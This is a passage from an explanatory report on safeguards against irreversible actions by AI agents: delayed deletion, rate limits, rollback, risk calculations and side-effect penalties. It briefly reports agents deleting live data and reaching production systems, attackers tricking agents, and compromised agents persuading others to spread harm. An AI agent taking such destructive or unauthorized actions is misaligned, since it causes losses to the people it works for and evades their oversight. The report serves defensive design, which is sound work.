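Making a replica more realistic can make it dangerous, because real credentials or connections let an agent reach live systems, as happened at PocketOS and in Anthropic's exercises. An engineer can remove these credentials and connections, but the test then cannot show what the agent would do with them.

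## Removing, delaying and containing irreversible actions

Mapping and testing are ways to find out what an action would do. A company can also take the action away from the agent, delay it, or limit how far its effects can spread. These measures can work even when nobody knows every dependency. For example, a company can remove an agent's ability to delete a database without knowing what else relies on that database.

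In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) work out when this kind of prevention is necessary and when weaker safeguards are enough. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own, and they describe it as preliminary. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate any of them from real agents.

### Probability, severity and blast radius

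Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

Blast radius here means how much an action can reach, such as the number of records. Severity falls if people can detect the harm in time and repair it. The probability of harm rises with the number of steps the agent takes between human checks. If each step independently has a 0.4% chance of causing harm, the chance is 4.7% over 12 steps and 38% over 120.

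Suppose a harmful action costs €100 per record, but the owner expects to recover 85% of that. If the action can reach 1,000 records, the expected harm over 12 steps is 4.7% × €15 × 1,000, or about €700. If an undeclared dependency exposes another 50,000 records, the expected harm is actually about €36,000, and the owner could not detect the error from the calculation.

Multiplying the factors' separate averages can also understate the average loss, because the factors tend to rise together. An attacker who tricks an agent into harmful actions may also hide the evidence and gain wider access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, this correlation made the average loss about 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

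Prevention avoids both problems. If the probability of an action is zero, its expected harm is zero however large the blast radius is.

### When detection cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee judge an agent by its average loss in the worst 1% of episodes, where an episode is one bounded piece of work. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of episodes. All of those episodes could fall within the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least

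$50,000 × 0.6% ÷ 1% = $30,000.

If the owner will accept a loss of only $2,500, the agent is unacceptable. Better detection and repair reduce the other losses but not this $30,000, so the owner has to make the irreversible action impossible or nearly impossible. An engineer can do this calculation before building anything.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that designers must defend the assumption for their own systems. If review stops the action with probability *q*, the minimum loss is multiplied by (1 − *q*). In their simulation, the irreversible actions often cost far more than $50,000, and the average loss in the worst 1% was about $148,000. Review would have to stop about 98.3% of these actions to bring that average down to $2,500.

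### Testing the assumption on delayed deletion

The assumption was true of the deletion at PocketOS, which took effect immediately. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The agent still acts before anyone reviews the request, but the deletion can be reversed during that time. The probability *q* becomes the chance that somebody notices the deletion and restores the volume before the 48 hours end.

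Suppose there is a 5% chance in each hour that somebody notices. The chance that somebody notices within 48 hours is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Reaching the 98.3% in the example above would take about 80 hours. Detection and repair can therefore replace prevention here if the delay is long enough for the people who use the data to notice.

Rarely used data needs a much longer delay. If people open one volume in ten only once a month, a 48-hour hold will save few of those volumes, and the overall chance of saving a volume drops to about 83%. A short delay also gives the least protection to the dependencies that a map is most likely to miss, such as a link used only for the annual accounts.

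The volume should become unavailable as soon as the agent deletes it. If it keeps working until the hold ends, nothing will alert anyone to a mistaken deletion, and the company will still lose the data two days later. Making the volume unavailable means that a mistaken deletion still causes an outage. The agent must not be able to shorten or bypass the hold.

Other actions have to be delayed before they take effect. A company can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, but it can't make a recipient forget what they have read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

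### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the economic value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it afterward and the benefits of preserving it were uncertain. Someone who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, with better information. They showed that losing this option by developing now is an extra cost, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

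The same reasoning applies to an old database. Suppose that keeping it permanently would cost €2,000, and that there is a 5% chance some program still needs it, in which case deleting it would cost €10,000.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep it for good | €2,000 |
| Delete it today (5% × €10,000) | €500 |
| Switch it off for a week at a cost of €50, then keep it only if a program fails (€50 + 5% × €2,000) | €150 |
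| Wait a week without learning anything, then delete it (€50 + €500) | €550 |

If the only options are deleting the database today and keeping it for good, deleting it is better. Waiting a week is better still, but only because the wait reveals whether anything depends on the database. A delay is therefore useful against undeclared dependencies even when the owner doesn't know what they are, as long as they are likely to show up during the delay.

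### Permissions, backups, rate limits and trading halts

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do directly, but not what other systems do with the results. The pump wholesaler's agent could edit only the order table, and its edit still led to a payment. Owners also need to understand what a permission allows, and PocketOS misunderstood what its domain token allowed. For irreversible actions, Nagaraj and Lee suggest a separate route that no agent controls, with its own authorization.

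A backup that the agent can't reach limits how much data a company can lose. With hourly copies and a restore procedure that works, the loss is at most about an hour of new records. The backup does not limit how long the service is down, and it can't retrieve money or information that has already left the company.

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time. If the wholesaler's agent can change six orders an hour, no wrong order can cost more than €10,000, and staff always notice within three hours, the total loss is at most €180,000. The three-hour limit is usually the least reliable of these assumptions, because it depends on people noticing. Rate limits would have helped greatly at Knight Capital, but they don't prevent a single ruinous request.

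Trading halts apply a similar idea to a whole market. US exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A halt limits how far prices can fall before traders get a pause, but prices can keep falling afterward, and trades already made still stand. The pause must also be long enough for people to act. In the gilt crisis of 2022, small pension schemes needed a week or two to send cash to their funds, so 15 minutes would have made little difference.

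A trading halt can speed up selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed them twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did.

### Many agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee show why using many agents does not average out the harm from a fault in a model they all share. Suppose an agent's own mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per episode, and there is a 3% chance of a fault in the shared model that adds one unit to every agent. The overall average is only 0.18 units per agent. But the fault is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of episodes, so the average harm in those is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75 units per agent. Adding agents evens out their individual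 mistakes but does not reduce the 0.6.

To reduce that part, the company has to expose a smaller share of its agents to the fault. If it updates half of them first and watches for trouble before updating the rest, a faulty update does about half as much damage. Using several different models has a similar effect, unless the agents influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on entirely different models would still share risk if they copied one another more under stress, though they call such copying a conjecture. In a herding experiment they cite, AI models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals had.

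Harm can also spread from agent to agent, for instance through shared passwords. What matters is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent goes on to compromise, which Nagaraj and Lee write as β. Below one, an outbreak dies out. Above one, it can reach a share *S* of a large fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

At β = 2, this share is about 80%. If the company divides the fleet into 16 isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5% of it. An attacker who gets into every group at once can still reach 80%.

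Isolating passwords and tools may not be enough if agents can message each other, because a compromised agent can persuade another to act. In one example, technical links alone give β = 0.8, which is safe. Messages add 0.4, and the outbreak then reaches 31% of the fleet. Adding the two values assumes that a persuaded agent spreads harm as readily as a hacked one, which may exaggerate the risk. The model also places links at random, whereas real agents tend to share a few busy tools.

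Separation has the same weakness as a dependency map, because an undeclared link can connect groups that look isolated, as happened with Amazon's regions.

### Undo for agents

If a company can't prevent or delay an action, it may still be able to reverse it. Few researchers have worked on this for agents. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a developer can always rewind an agent's context by cutting off the later text, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the outside world.

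*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan et al., 2025) presents a group of agents that repair cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a different safeguard, STRATUS makes each repair a limited transaction and records the actions taken. If a measure of severity shows that the repair has failed, an undo agent reverses those actions. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Reliable undo can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, because the agent can try a repair and reverse it if it fails.

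In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) use a program to handle recovery instead of relying on the agent's reasoning. The program logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs compensating actions in reverse order, such as canceling a flight the agent had booked. In simulated airline customer service, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent. Declining a request without leaving anything half done also counted as a success.

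In a harder test, closer to a real emergency, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC left no unwanted bookings in two of three runs, but left the customer with unwanted flights in the other. SagaLLM, which plans its compensations in advance, succeeded in one run, and ordinary agents succeeded in none. With a more advanced model, every method failed all three runs. Three runs are too few for a reliable ranking, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it.

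A system can also undo far more than it needs to. In a scheduling task with a permanent machine fault, SagaLLM kept replanning once the researchers removed its limits, and it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations (actions meant to undo earlier ones). In a live system, each would have been a real action.

When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as harmless. This is convenient for tools that only read data, but it is the wrong default for tools with undeclared effects. Waghmare and Sufi instead class an unrecognized tool as irreversible. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes tracing a failure through a graph of task steps and rolling back the steps that depend on the failed one, but this works only for dependencies in the graph.

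Even a successful undo can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let somebody else edit it afterward, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later work in all eight trials. Merging the changes instead kept the later work in all eight, but in the four where both edits affected the same line, it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to resolve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing actions is harder with several agents, because reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

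People also need to know when undo will fail. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a screen that shows users, before they approve a rollback, which steps the system can and can't undo. A user who sees that a payment can't be undone can phone the bank instead of assuming that the rollback will return the money.

### Penalties for side effects

An older line of research tried to train agents to avoid irreversible changes by themselves. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the best-known method in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first published in 2018. An agent normally learns by maximizing a reward. Their method subtracts a penalty for every situation that the agent has made harder to reach than if it had done nothing:

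penalty = average over all situations of max(0, reachability after doing nothing − reachability after the action).

Suppose a world has four possible situations, all reachable, and two of them require an unbroken vase. If the agent breaks the vase, the reachability of those two falls from 1 to 0, and the penalty is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Moving the vase adds little or no penalty, because the agent can move it back.

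The method compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Comparing it with its starting state instead would give the agent a reason to stop changes that other people want. In the researchers' sushi restaurant example, the agent might take a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues redefined the penalty to measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In 2020 they applied the idea to a much larger game world, using only one such goal, which was randomly generated. The same year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

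All of these methods need a model of what actions do, either supplied by a programmer or learned from experience. An agent that knows only the order table would see that it can change 400 back to 40 and calculate a penalty of zero. It would have to know about the billing program to penalize the action. The researchers worked in small simulated worlds where every consequence was part of the simulation, so their results are weak evidence about agents in live companies.

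Newer tools apply a similar test before each action instead of during training. POLAR, for example, searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed tool call, and rejects the call if it doesn't seem reversible enough. The search relies on a formal description of how things are related, so it can miss the same undeclared dependencies.

### When delay does the damage

Delaying action is a poor safeguard when a system is already failing. Before the Iberian blackout, staff had to connect voltage-lowering equipment by hand and ran out of time. Chen and colleagues argue that people can hardly keep up with failures in modern clouds. Faster work may bring large gains. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* cites one operator whose system cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. Another operator reported a median of 4.2 seconds to carry out a plan and a 7.1% rate of agent-caused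 errors. The review warns that every such report from live use comes from the company that built the agent.

Delayed deletion can make an emergency worse. Suppose a database stops because its disk is full. An agent could fix this by deleting old log files, but not if a 48-hour hold keeps the deleted files on the same disk. The company would need a spare disk for held files or a pre-approved exception for logs.

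Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on the costs. Suppose an outage costs €1,000 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, so waiting costs €10,000. The agent's repair has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of €500,000, and a reviewer would catch 80% of such mistakes. Approval then prevents an average loss of €4,000, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should go ahead. If an undeclared dependency raises the possible loss to €5 million, approval prevents an average loss of €40,000 and the agent should wait, but the person setting the rule may not know which case applies.

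Restrictions also reduce how much useful work an agent can do alone. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of an agent doing simulated office and customer-service tasks. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without stopping for approval. People who must approve so many routine steps may stop reading the requests.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest matching checks to the current risk, with fewer checks on low-stakes tasks in stable conditions. This would remove many needless interruptions, but it doesn't settle what to do in an emergency, when the risk is high and time is short. Google's *AI in SRE* describes work on both speed and risk, with agents that repair services by themselves and strict limits on what they may do.

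A reasonable compromise is to let an agent take reversible steps immediately and make it wait before irreversible ones. The company has to decide which steps are reversible before an emergency, but an emergency can change whether a step is reversible, as Amazon's October 2025 outage did for server shutdowns.
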